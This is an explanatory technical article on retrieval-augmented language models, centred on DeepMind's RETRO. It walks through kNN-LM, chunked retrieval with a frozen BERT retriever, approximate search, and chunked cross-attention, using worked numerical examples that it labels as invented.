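# Retrieval-augmented language models such as RETRO: how external memory changes next-token prediction

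## What is a language model with an external memory?

A retrieval-augmented language model predicts text with the help of passages it fetches, as it goes, from a large store of other text. An ordinary language model draws only on its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. A retrieval-augmented one also has a retrieval database outside the weights, which its operators can search, enlarge or edit without retraining the network. Most such systems today paste the fetched text into the model's ordinary input, next to the user's question. RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), released by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in December 2021, instead feeds the fetched text through layers inside the network built for that purpose. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) gave it a database of up to 1.75 trillion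 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Earlier retrieval models had searched a few billion tokens at most.

The same paper gave two reasons for the design besides better prediction. People could read the retrieved passages to see what an output was based on, and they could update or partly correct the model by changing the database. Both benefits depend on how much of an output comes from the database rather than the weights.

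### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

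p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In practice the units are tokens. In English most tokens correspond to words, but in other languages a word tends to break into several tokens. For example, a twelve-word German title in the textbook comes to 27 tokens. RETRO has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each of its predictions is a list of 128,000 probabilities that add up to 1.

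The network computes that list from the text and its weights, of which the largest RETRO has about 7.5 billion. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of some real text. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the token that actually follows and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have received more probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next.

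Training a model to predict the next token also puts facts into its weights. A network can better predict the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if its weights somehow encode that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. A model's knowledge in the weights is what it can produce from its trained parameters alone. An editor can't look up the fact about Woolf as a separate entry, because the numbers that encode it also affect many other predictions.

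### Embeddings and attention

The network turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it, with similar tokens lying close together. In the largest RETRO model, the list has 4,096 entries. At the start, the embedding of "it" is the same in every sentence, so it doesn't reflect the words around it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could mean the chicken (if the sentence continues "was too tired") or the road (if it continues "was too wide"). To predict what follows, the network has to add information about both the chicken and the road to the embedding of "it".

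Attention does this. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made it the basis of the transformer, the type of network behind RETRO and nearly all large language models. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "it", the layer compares the query of "it" with the key of each token in view. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length, √d. The result is a score, high where query and key match. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total. With invented scores of 2 for "chicken", 2 for "road" and 0 for "cross", the shares come to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The output is the sum of the values, each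 multiplied by its share:

output = Σⱼ shareⱼ · valueⱼ,  where share = softmax(query · key / √d)

The layer adds this output to the vector for "it", which now carries something of the chicken and something of the road.

Attention is called self-attention when the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. A language model masks it so that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens; otherwise the network could copy the token it has to predict. Each layer of the largest RETRO runs 32 of these operations in parallel, followed by a small network that processes each position separately, and the model stacks 32 such layers. After the last layer, a final multiplication gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

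Cross-attention applies attention to two texts, taking the queries from one and the keys and values from the other. Vaswani and colleagues used it for translation, where the half of the network that generates German needs information from the English sentence. In RETRO, the queries come from the text the model is generating, and the keys and values come from the retrieved passages. Each position in the new text can then use a word in a passage about as directly as an earlier word in its own sentence.

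### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers judge a language model's predictions on held-out text, which was not used in training. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next at each position. It is zero for a model that is certain and right every time, and it grows quickly when the model gives the correct token very little probability. Perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well, on average, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the total loss, in bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte). Lower is better for all three measures.

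Suppose a held-out text has four tokens and takes up 16 bytes, and the model gave the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 8. The loss is 2 bits per token (1.39 with natural logarithms, which most papers use), the perplexity is 2² = 4, and the loss per byte is 8/16 = 0.5 bits.

*The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced a widely used 800-gigabyte collection of text, measured 1.23 bits per byte for OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model and 0.72 for its largest GPT-3 model. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces 0.293 tokens per byte on that collection, or about one token for every 3.4 bytes. The two scores therefore correspond to perplexities of roughly 18 and 5.5.

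Dividing by bytes accounts for differences between tokenizers. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest in building very small models, reports that the average token is about 2.4 bytes long with a vocabulary of 1,024 and 3.7 bytes with one of 8,192. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token is a poor way to compare models with different vocabularies. Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that they preferred bits per byte because it does not depend on the tokenizer.

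Bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenizers. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested it on models that had learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A neutral measure would give all of these models the same score, but bits per byte favoured some vocabularies over others, with the best score near 24,000 tokens on English web text. For one network that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers, they found that bits per byte correlated only weakly with results on four benchmarks (the strongest correlation was −0.30). These findings don't affect comparisons between RETRO and a plain transformer that uses the same tokenizer, but they call for some caution when comparing RETRO's scores with those of other laboratories' models.

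### Why put the memory outside the weights?

Larger networks predict better, and Borgeaud and colleagues gave two reasons. More parameters mean more computation for every token and more room to memorise the training data. Adding parameters increases both, so a network large enough to memorise the opening date of a provincial railway also does its full computation for every "of" and "the". RETRO was an attempt to "decouple" computation from memorisation. The network would do the computation, and a database, which takes disk space and time to search, would hold much of the text the network would otherwise have to memorise.

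In the survey *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a memory explicit if it is a distinct store with its own means of look-up and update, and implicit if it is a by-product of the network's normal operation. They leave trained weights out of this scheme, though they acknowledge that weights encode knowledge. A network's weights still hold facts after a database is attached. RETRO's network was also trained on a huge body of text, and only experiments can show how far its stored knowledge is separated from its weights.

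### The simplest case: kNN-LM

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a memory that needs no new layers or further training, which they called kNN-LM, for "k nearest neighbours". They suspected that recognising two similar contexts is easier than predicting what comes next in either. For example, an English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuation, even if they can't name any of his books.

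The method runs a trained language model once over a corpus. At every position, it saves a pair consisting of the context vector, a list of 1,024 numbers the network computed from the preceding text, and the token that came next. These pairs form the retrieval database. For example, a sentence about Mahler's opera programme that ends in "including Bizet's Carmen" adds one pair for each of its tokens, and the last pair contains the vector for everything up to "Bizet's" and the token "Carmen".

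When the model has to predict, it processes the present text as usual and arrives at its own probabilities, p_LM, and at a context vector. A search program finds the k stored vectors nearest to that vector; Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024. Each of these neighbours then adds weight to the token saved with it, and more of it the nearer the neighbour lies. If dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i, then

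p_kNN(y) = (sum of e^(−dᵢ) over neighbours whose token is y) / (sum of e^(−dᵢ) over all neighbours)

which is the softmax again, applied to negative distances. The final prediction mixes the two:

p = λ·p_kNN + (1−λ)·p_LM

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the database gets. The researchers chose it by testing values on held-out text and used the same value for every token.

Here is an example in which the town, the sentences and all the numbers are invented. The text so far reads "The clock tower in Velden was built in", and the correct next token is "1887". The model alone gives it a probability of only 0.02. The search returns three neighbours. Two come from other sentences about the Velden tower, at distances 1 and 2, and "1887" followed both. The third concerns a tower in another town, at distance 3, and "1902" followed it. The values of e^(−d) are 0.368, 0.135 and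 0.050, so "1887" receives (0.368 + 0.135)/0.553 = 0.91 of the neighbours' probability and "1902" the remaining 0.09. With λ = 0.25:

| Next token | Model alone (p_LM) | Neighbours (p_kNN) | Mixture (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| the | 0.30 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1902 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| all others | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |

"1887" is now the most probable token, and its loss has fallen from 5.6 bits to 2.0. If the true next token had been "the", the neighbours would have made the prediction slightly worse. The mixture never falls below (1−λ) times the model's own probability, so at λ = 0.25 a useless set of neighbours adds at most 0.42 bits to the loss on a token, while a good set can reduce it by many times that. This asymmetry helps explain why such a crude mixture works.

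The method lowers perplexity. On Wikitext-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Khandelwal and colleagues cut the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 18.65 to 16.12, a reduction of about a fifth of a bit per token, using a database that held only the model's own training text. Borgeaud and colleagues later reimplemented the method with their own model and saw a similar drop, from 22.96 to 19.54, with λ set to 0.118 and a database covering all of Wikipedia.

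The gains were clearest on names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. For a passage on a singer who appeared "as Micaela in Bizet's", the model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, and the neighbours gave it 0.624. In a passage about a New Zealand rugby tour of 1888–89, the word to predict after "impact on the" was "development". The model gave it 0.124 and the neighbours 0.998. Several stored contexts ended in the same three words, but nearly all the weight went to a sentence about the same tour and its captain. Matching short word sequences could not have singled out that sentence, and mixing in a model that relies on such sequences improved perplexity by only 0.2.

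Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the network could memorise the same text in its weights, which would make the search unnecessary. They removed dropout, a training technique that discourages memorisation. The network then learned its training text perfectly, with a loss of zero, but became much worse on new text. Its perplexity there was 28.59, against 17.96 for the ordinary model. Mixing this memorising network with the ordinary one improved perplexity by 0.1 points, while adding the database improved it by 1.9. The weights could therefore hold the text, but storing it there made the network worse at representing which contexts are similar, at least with this way of training.

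A further experiment bears on whether memory can be separated from computation. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and the same architecture trained on about 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 15.17. When the first model could search the 3 billion tokens, most of which it had never trained on, its perplexity fell to 13.73. For a network of this size, searching the larger dataset worked better than training on it, though a larger network would presumably have gained more from that training. A database also helped a model predict a different kind of text. One trained on Wikipedia scored 34.84 on a collection of books, and 20.47 when given a database of books, with the best λ now 0.65. Training on books instead gave 11.89, so the database closed about 63% of the gap.

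Recalled knowledge explains at most part of these gains. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without retrieval, by combining predictions from two different points inside the network. kNN-LM takes its context vector from a different point than the one the model uses for its own prediction, so part of what looks like memory is the benefit of combining two predictions from the same network. The study also found that approximate search generalised better than exact search, which would be surprising if the gain came only from finding the right fact. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so lower perplexity doesn't show whether the method helps a model write or reason.

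### Two limits

In kNN-LM, the search results arrive only after the network's layers have finished, so the network cannot use the retrieved text in its computation. Each neighbour contributes only the single token that followed it. Suppose the invented text had read "When the Velden clock tower turned one hundred, the year was", where the answer is 1987. A stored sentence giving the building date, 1887, would let a reader work out the answer, but in kNN-LM it can only raise the probability of "1887", which is wrong. The network also cannot discount a neighbour that is about the wrong tower, because neighbours are weighted only by distance, and λ is the same whether they are excellent or worthless. Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that this approach limits the model's ability to reason about the retrieved text. A successor called SPALM added a small network that adjusts the influence of the retrieved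 data, but the rest of the model still ran without using that data. RETRO uses cross-attention layers to bring the words of the retrieved passages into the computation while it is still under way.

The other limit is size. Storing one vector of 1,024 numbers for every token takes about 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, by Borgeaud and colleagues' count. At that rate, RETRO's 1.75 trillion tokens would need some 6,500 terabytes. Compression can reduce this. For kNN-LM, Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each vector to 64 bytes for the search, and at that size Wikipedia would fit into about 256 gigabytes. But on Wikitext-103 they used the full vectors to compute distances, because the compressed ones gave a worse perplexity, 16.5 instead of 16.06.

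Compression also doesn't reduce the number of entries or searches. kNN-LM runs a search for every token it predicts, and a pass over 250,000 tokens of validation text took about 25 minutes with a database of only 103 million entries. RETRO stores and searches text in chunks of 64 consecutive tokens, with one embedding per chunk. This reduces the number of entries needed for Wikipedia from kNN-LM's 4 billion to about 60 million, shrinks the index to 215 gigabytes, and lets the model search once every 64 tokens.

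## How does RETRO find passages for a text it is still writing?

RETRO searches its database with the text it has just finished and uses the results to predict what comes next. The model handles text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, divided into 32 chunks of 64. Once chunk 1 is complete, RETRO finds stored passages that resemble it and uses them to predict chunk 2. It then searches with chunk 2 to help predict chunk 3, and so on. Chunk 1 has nothing before it, so the model predicts it without retrieved passages.

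If Cᵤ stands for chunk number u and Ret(Cᵤ) for the passages that a search with it returns, then the model gives each token in chunk u the probability

p(token | all earlier tokens, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁))

The list stops at u−1 because a search with chunk u would need tokens that the model has not yet predicted.

### Keys, values and distances

The database is a list of pairs, each with a key to search by and a value to return. (These are not the keys and values of an attention layer.) The value is the text of two consecutive chunks from one document, 128 tokens in all, and the key is an embedding of the first chunk only. When a search matches that key, the first chunk is called the neighbour, the second its continuation, and the two together a passage. A typical chunk appears in two pairs, once as a possible neighbour and once as the continuation of the chunk before it.

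The embeddings come from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 for analysing text rather than writing it. BERT gives every token a vector that reflects the words on both sides of it. RETRO's retriever, the component that chooses the passages, averages these vectors over the 64 tokens of a chunk to get a single vector. It embeds the query chunk in the same way and measures how far the query C lies from a stored chunk N by the squared L2 distance:

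d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

To measure the distance between two embeddings, the retriever subtracts one from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. For example, if embeddings had two numbers each, a query at (0.2, 0.9) would be 0.05 away from a stored chunk at (0.3, 0.7) and 1.00 away from one at (0.8, 0.1). The retriever returns the k chunks with the smallest distances, and k was 2 during training.

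This crude measure finds related text. Borgeaud and colleagues searched within Wikipedia and counted how many links separated each article from the articles its neighbours came from. The distance was usually two or three links, compared with more than five for random pairs of articles, and the best-ranked neighbours tended to be the closest.

### What a search returns

One test text was the Wikipedia article on *Great Circle*, a 2021 novel by Maggie Shipstead. Its first chunk gives the title, author, publisher, publication date and a prize shortlisting, then begins the synopsis and breaks off mid-sentence because each chunk ends after 64 tokens. The chunk's two nearest neighbours both came from an article on a different novel, Ann Patchett's *The Dutch House*; the database held two copies of that article. It opens with the same kinds of facts in nearly the same order, then turns to the plot.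 The second chunk of the *Great Circle* article is also about the plot. The retrieved passages showed how such an article tends to continue, although they contained no facts about Shipstead's book.

If a neighbour resembles the chunk just finished, its continuation will probably resemble the chunk to come. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) give this reason for fetching continuations in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*. An experiment by Borgeaud and colleagues supports the idea. They trained versions of a small RETRO (247 million parameters) that received only part of each passage, and tested them on C4, a collection of web pages.

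| Text the model receives | Bits per byte | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.987 | 0% |
| Neighbours only | 0.950 | 22% |
| Continuations only | 0.895 | 56% |
| Both | 0.822 | 100% |

The continuation improves prediction more than twice as much as the neighbour does, although the search doesn't use the continuation to find matches. Together, they improve prediction by more than the sum of their separate gains. A plausible explanation is that the network can use the neighbour to estimate how well the continuation is likely to fit.

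### Why the retriever is frozen

BERT's weights stay fixed while RETRO trains, so researchers call it a frozen retriever. Each training text is already complete, so all its searches can run in advance. Borgeaud and colleagues computed the neighbours of all training chunks beforehand and saved them with the data, because live searches could not keep up with the training. The user guide for NVIDIA's version of RETRO prescribes the same procedure. RETRO trained on about 419 billion tokens, or 6.6 billion chunks. Running one search per chunk, one after another, would take about two years at 10 milliseconds each. Searches done in advance can run on many machines at once, and the results remain valid for every model trained on the same data.

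If BERT were trained along with the rest of the model, its embeddings would shift, and the stored keys would go out of date and need recomputing. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2024) describes a RETRO with 48 billion parameters. Embedding its 19 billion chunks took about 3,054 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and training the model with retrieval took about 70,000 GPU hours over 32,500 steps. Recomputing the keys every thousand steps would therefore have added nearly 100,000 GPU hours, more than the training itself.

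Freezing BERT also makes it easy to enlarge the database. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation. The researchers only had to embed the additional chunks with the same BERT and could leave RETRO's weights unchanged.

The drawback is that the retriever never learns which passages help. It ranks them by similarity to the last chunk, and similar text can be useless for predicting the next chunk. BERT may not be the best choice either. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) tested several retrievers by adding the text they found to the input of unmodified language models. Averaged BERT embeddings helped less than a search that matches words. RETRO's design doesn't require BERT, and Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann built their RETRO models with a different embedding network, MiniLM.

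### Keeping the answer out of the search results

During training, the database contains the texts that the model is learning to predict. A search with the fifth chunk of a document could therefore return that same chunk as an exact match, along with the sixth chunk as its continuation. The model could then learn to copy the sixth chunk from the search result. To prevent this, Borgeaud and colleagues discarded all neighbours that came from the same document as the training text. NVIDIA's code does this by dropping every chunk whose document ID matches that of the query.

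This kind of filter can't recognise a second copy of a document under another ID. The two copies of the *Dutch House* article show that such duplicates exist. If both were in the database while the model trained on one of them, the filter would remove that one, but the search could still return the other, including the text the model is supposed to predict.

### Searching 28 billion keys

The evaluation database held about a third of MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of some 5 trillion tokens in ten languages. It included all of the collection's web pages (about 978 billion tokens), GitHub code (375 billion), news (237 billion) and Wikipedia articles (13 billion). Books make up more of MassiveText than all of these together, but the researchers included only 4% of them, or some 137 billion tokens. The database had 28 billion keys, and its index took up 93 terabytes.

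RETRO uses approximate search because comparing each query with all 28 billion keys would be far too slow. The search checks only the most promising part of the database, so it sometimes misses a close neighbour. With ScaNN, a software library for such searches, a query took about 10 milliseconds, or about 0.16 milliseconds per token, since one search serves 64 tokens. Search time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the database adds only a small fixed amount of time.

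NVIDIA's researchers used another library, Faiss, and the *InstructRetro* paper describes their set-up in detail. The program first groups the keys into about 4.2 million clusters, each with a central point. For every query, it finds the nearest central points and compares the query only with the keys in those clusters. It therefore misses any close neighbour that lies just outside them. The program also compresses the keys, so that the index for 19 billion chunks fits into less than one terabyte of memory.

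To measure what this loses, Wang and colleagues searched for 10,000 chunks taken from the database, counting a success if the chunk itself was among the first 2,000 results. When the program searched 65,536 clusters, or 1.6% of the total, it found every chunk and took 21 milliseconds per query. With 4,096 clusters, it found 93% in 4 milliseconds, and the researchers chose this faster setting. The true rate of missed neighbours is probably higher than 7%, because the test always has an exact copy of the query to find and RETRO uses 2 results in training rather than 2,000. But in a database this large, the next-best neighbour may often be nearly as useful as the missed one.

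### When the subject changes

RETRO finds passages for a chunk by searching with the chunk before it, so the passages can be off topic when the subject changes. In the *Great Circle* article, the second chunk describes the novel's plot, in which a Hollywood actress tries to make a film about a vanished aviator. The search with that chunk returned two passages about films, one on a director looking for a forgotten actress and one on a film student. These are of little use for the third chunk, which moves from the plot to the novel's reception.

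The search with the third chunk returned two passages from the reception sections of articles on other books. Both mentioned the review site Book Marks, which the third chunk also cites, but the model had already had to predict that name without them. The passages did help with the fourth chunk, which quotes *Publishers Weekly*. They contained the magazine's name, and the model's loss on those words fell markedly. After a change of subject, suitable passages can therefore arrive up to 64 tokens late.

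More frequent searches reduce the delay. Ram and colleagues tried different intervals and found that predictions were best when their system searched as often as possible, but they chose to search every four tokens to limit running time. They also found that predictions were worse when the query length had to equal the interval, as it does in RETRO, which uses 64 tokens for both. For retrievers based on embeddings, queries of 64 tokens worked best. RETRO's chunks may therefore be a good length for a query but too long as an interval between searches. How much the long interval worsens predictions could differ in RETRO, since Ram and colleagues put the passages in the prompt and did not train their language models to use them.

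### Short prompts and fresher passages

Fixed chunks cause another problem when people use the model. If a user types a 10-token question, the first chunk is not yet full, so the model writes the next 54 tokens without any passages from the database. A short answer would end before the first search.

Wang, Ping and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) dealt with this in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval*, for which they rebuilt RETRO from scratch because DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained models. Their program puts 54 meaningless filler tokens in front of the question, a method called left padding. The question then ends exactly where the first chunk ends, so the program can run a search and the model can use the retrieved passages from the first token of the answer. Borgeaud and colleagues had done the same in their question-answering tests, and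 Wang, Ping and colleagues made it a general rule.

Padding also helps with longer prompts. Without it, a prompt of 100 tokens fills one chunk and 36 tokens of the next, so the model begins its reply with passages retrieved using only the first 64 tokens, which may be the least relevant part of the prompt. With 28 filler tokens in front, the prompt fills exactly two chunks, and the search uses the prompt's last 64 tokens.

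The same trick lets the program search more often than once per chunk. After writing a token, the program can remove one filler token from the left so that the text again ends at a chunk boundary, then search with the latest 64 tokens. Wang and colleagues call the number of tokens written between two searches the retrieval step. The original RETRO uses a step of 64. Reducing it to 1 means running a new search for every token.

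Searching for new passages more often slows generation. In Wang and colleagues' system, a search took about 4 milliseconds when the program handled many queries together, but about 0.1 seconds for a single query, as when one user is waiting for a reply. At that speed, the searches for a 200-token reply would take 20 seconds with a step of 1 and 0.4 seconds with a step of 64. The researchers recommend small steps for short answers, where accurate passages matter most, and large steps for long texts. They used a step of 64 in their own tests of longer writing, with up to 200 tokens per text.

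## How do fetched passages change the next-token probabilities?

RETRO uses a small extra network, the encoder, to turn the fetched passages into vectors, rather than adding the passages to the text that the model is continuing. At certain layers, the main network adds a weighted mix of these vectors to the vectors it is computing for its own text. The last layer then computes next-token probabilities from the altered vectors in the same way as it would without retrieval.

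During training, the program adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of whole texts. For a text X of l chunks with m tokens each, Borgeaud and colleagues define it as

L(X | θ, D) = Σᵤ Σᵢ log p_θ(token i of chunk u | all earlier tokens, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁))

where u runs over the chunks, i runs over the tokens in a chunk, θ stands for RETRO's weights and D for the retrieval database. The database enters the formula only through the passages, Ret. An edit to the database can therefore change a prediction only if it changes what some search returns. Without the Ret terms, this would be the ordinary formula for a language model, so RETRO's loss can be compared directly with that of a plain transformer.

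The next-token prediction loss trains both the encoder and the layers that use its output, so nobody has to label the useful words in a passage. If drawing on a certain word would have given the true next token more probability, training adjusts the weights so that the network draws on such words more. Training doesn't change the retriever, because BERT's weights are frozen.

### One pass through the network

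An ordinary transformer layer has two steps. Self-attention (ATTN) moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (FFW) then processes each position separately. A RETRO layer has a third step between them, chunked cross-attention (CCA). If H stands for the vectors of the text and E for the encoded passages, the two kinds of layer are

ordinary layer: FFW(ATTN(H))

RETRO layer: FFW(CCA(ATTN(H), E))

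RETRO has cross-attention in every third layer, and each position can draw on the passages fetched for only one chunk. In the original transformer, every layer of the half that writes the translation had cross-attention, and every position could draw on the whole source sentence. RETRO's two smaller models have 12 layers, with cross-attention in layers 6, 9 and 12. In the two larger models it starts at layer 9, according to the paper's table of settings, though the main text gives layer 6 for all sizes.

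In the largest model, the text goes through eight ordinary layers before passages enter at layer 9. The remaining layers can work on what the passages contributed, which kNN-LM's design rules out. For example, if the model has to predict the year the Velden tower turned one hundred, a RETRO layer could bring in the building date, 1887, and later layers could in principle add a hundred to it. A trained model won't necessarily do this calculation.

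### The encoder

The encoder is a two-layer transformer with about 19 million parameters, roughly 0.25% of the largest RETRO model. It uses vectors of 896 numbers in every RETRO model, even where the main network uses 4,096.

Unlike the main network, the encoder that reads the fetched passages is bidirectional, so each token in a passage can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. Seeing later tokens doesn't reveal any answers, because the passage is already complete and the encoder doesn't have to predict it. If a passage begins "Built in 1887, the Velden clock tower", the vector for "1887" can reflect that this is the year the tower was built. With backward attention only, the vector could reflect no more than "Built in 1887".

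The encoder handles each passage separately. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), who reimplemented RETRO in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, explain that this reduces computation, since the work of self-attention grows with the square of the text's length. Two passages of 128 tokens need 2 × 128² = 32,768 comparisons between tokens when encoded separately and 256² = 65,536 when encoded as one text. With 40 passages, which the largest model can use at evaluation, separate encoding reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 40. However, it also prevents the encoder from comparing one passage with another.

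The encoder outputs one vector for every token in a passage, whereas the retriever compresses a chunk into one summary vector. The main network can therefore later pick out a single name or date from the passage.

The encoder also takes in the chunk used to fetch the passage. Its first layer has its own cross-attention step, where the queries come from the passage and the keys and values come from the chunk's 64 vectors. If a passage mentions towers in two towns, the encoder can use the chunk to adjust the vectors for the relevant town.

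The main network computes these chunk vectors in its first RETRO layer, just after self-attention, so it has to run partway before the encoder can start. *core.models.retro.decoder_attention*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's version of RETRO, describes the two networks as "computationally intertwined". In NVIDIA's code, the encoder runs inside the first RETRO layer, and all later RETRO layers reuse its output. Google's translation-style model T5, by contrast, finishes encoding its input before it starts generating output.

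The encoder produces different vectors for the same passage when different input chunks fetch it, so its output can't be computed once for the whole database and stored. Only the retriever's embeddings, one per stored chunk, can be computed in advance.

### Chunked cross-attention

Let h be the vector at one position in the text, and let y₁, y₂, … be the encoded tokens of the passages that this position may use. In its simplest form, cross-attention computes

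CA(h, Y) = Σⱼ sⱼ · (yⱼV),  where s = softmax over j of (hQ) · (yⱼK)

As in self-attention, Q, K and V are the trained matrices for queries, keys and values, and the layer adds the output to h.

With two passages of 128 tokens, the attention softmax covers 256 tokens. Suppose the text reads "The clock tower in Velden was built in", and the token "1887" in one passage gets a score of 5 while the other 255 tokens get 0. Its share is e⁵/(e⁵ + 255), or 37%. A score of 8 would give it 92%. A token needs a clear match to stand out from so many others, but with a high enough score it can supply almost all of the attention output.

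The added vectors change the probabilities through the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In the kNN-LM example, the network alone gave "1887" a probability of 0.02. If the added vectors raise its score by 4 and leave the other scores unchanged, its odds rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.53. kNN-LM, which mixes in the neighbours' probabilities with weight λ = 0.25, raised it only to 0.24 and could not have raised it above 0.27.

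kNN-LM's fixed mixture also limits the damage from bad neighbours, to 0.42 bits per token at that λ. RETRO has no such limit. If a passage about another tower raises the final score of "1902" instead, the probability of the right year can fall by any amount. Only training keeps this in check, by teaching the network when to discount a passage.

RETRO can discount a passage because the weight each passage receives depends on its content and on the text so far. The same softmax sets the weights for both passages, so a relevant one can receive nearly all of the weight. The search distances don't affect the weights because the network doesn't receive them. The retriever's ranking has no effect either, since swapping the two passages would leave the weighted sum unchanged. The sum can include any number of passages, so a model trained with two can run with ten or forty.

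Softmax shares always add up to 1, however, so the layer can't give every passage zero weight. At best, it can give most of the weight to tokens whose values are close to zero. *Deep Fusion Memory* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) can reduce the influence of retrieval more directly. It multiplies the output of each attention operation by a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute for each token. When the model runs, a small trained network predicts the embeddings of the chunks that a search would have returned, and the main network uses these predictions instead of retrieved text, through cross-attention in four of its layers.

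Cross-attention also uses the position of each token in a passage. RETRO aligns every passage with the chunk used to fetch it, as if both began at the same point. The last token of the chunk then lines up with the last token of the neighbour, and the first token of the next chunk lines up with the first token of the continuation. For each pair of text token and passage token, the layer adds a term to the attention score that depends on the distance between their aligned positions. Because each position predicts the next token, the layer can learn to attend one place ahead in the passage. When the passage is a near copy of the text, shifted by a few words, the layer has to find the right place by content instead.

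### Twelve tokens in three chunks

When the model predicts a token, it must not use passages retrieved using that token or any later one. Borgeaud and colleagues illustrate this rule with a 12-token text split into three chunks of 4. If each word counts as one token, the invented sentence "The clock tower in Velden was built in 1887 by a local" splits into "The clock tower in", "Velden was built in" and "1887 by a local".

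| Positions | Tokens at these positions | Tokens they predict | Passages they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The, clock, tower | clock, tower, in | None |
| 4–7 | in, Velden, was, built | Velden, was, built, in | Those fetched with chunk 1, "The clock tower in" |
| 8–11 | in, 1887, by, a | 1887, by, a, local | Those fetched with chunk 2, "Velden was built in" |
| 12 | local | Token 13 | Those fetched with chunk 3, "1887 by a local" |

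The groups start one position earlier than the chunks do. Position 4 holds the last token of chunk 1, yet it reads the passages fetched with chunk 1. This is legitimate because the vector at position 4 serves to predict token 5. By then tokens 1 to 4 are all known, and the search used nothing else. Norlund and colleagues express the same rule through the token to be predicted:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(C_c₍ₜ₊₁₎₋₁)),  where c(i) = i/m rounded up

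The function c gives the number of the chunk that contains a token. For t = 4 and m = 4, token 5 is in chunk 2, so the list of passages ends with those fetched for chunk 1. For t = 3, token 4 is in chunk 1, so the list is empty.

The early start matters at position 8, where the model has to predict "1887". Only the search with chunk 2 included the name Velden. If the passages from that search were available only after chunk 3 had begun, the model would have to predict the year using passages about clock towers in general.

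Starting one more position earlier would leak the answer. At position 7, the model has read "built" and has to predict "in". The search query "Velden was built in" already includes "in", so its results would probably contain "was built in". With access to them, the model would perform better in training than in use, because when it writes new text, it can't search with a word it hasn't written yet.

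An error of this kind would be easy to overlook. In training, the program processes all 2,048 tokens at once, with the passages for every chunk already in memory. If the groups were off by one, the program would still run, but the loss would be lower than it should be. The simplified code that Borgeaud and colleagues published aligns the groups by shifting the positions. For the 12-token text, it drops positions 1 to 3, adds three blanks at the end, and cuts the result into rows of four: positions 4–7, positions 8–11, and position 12 with the blanks. It then pairs each row with the passages for the chunk of the same number and moves the results back into place.

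No step in the network lets a position see its own future. In self-attention, the program sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a share of zero. The feed-forward network handles each position alone. Cross-attention uses passages fetched with a chunk that is already complete, and the encoder adds information only from that chunk and the text before it. Since each step is safe, so is any stack of them. (The training program must still keep the document's own text out of the search results.)

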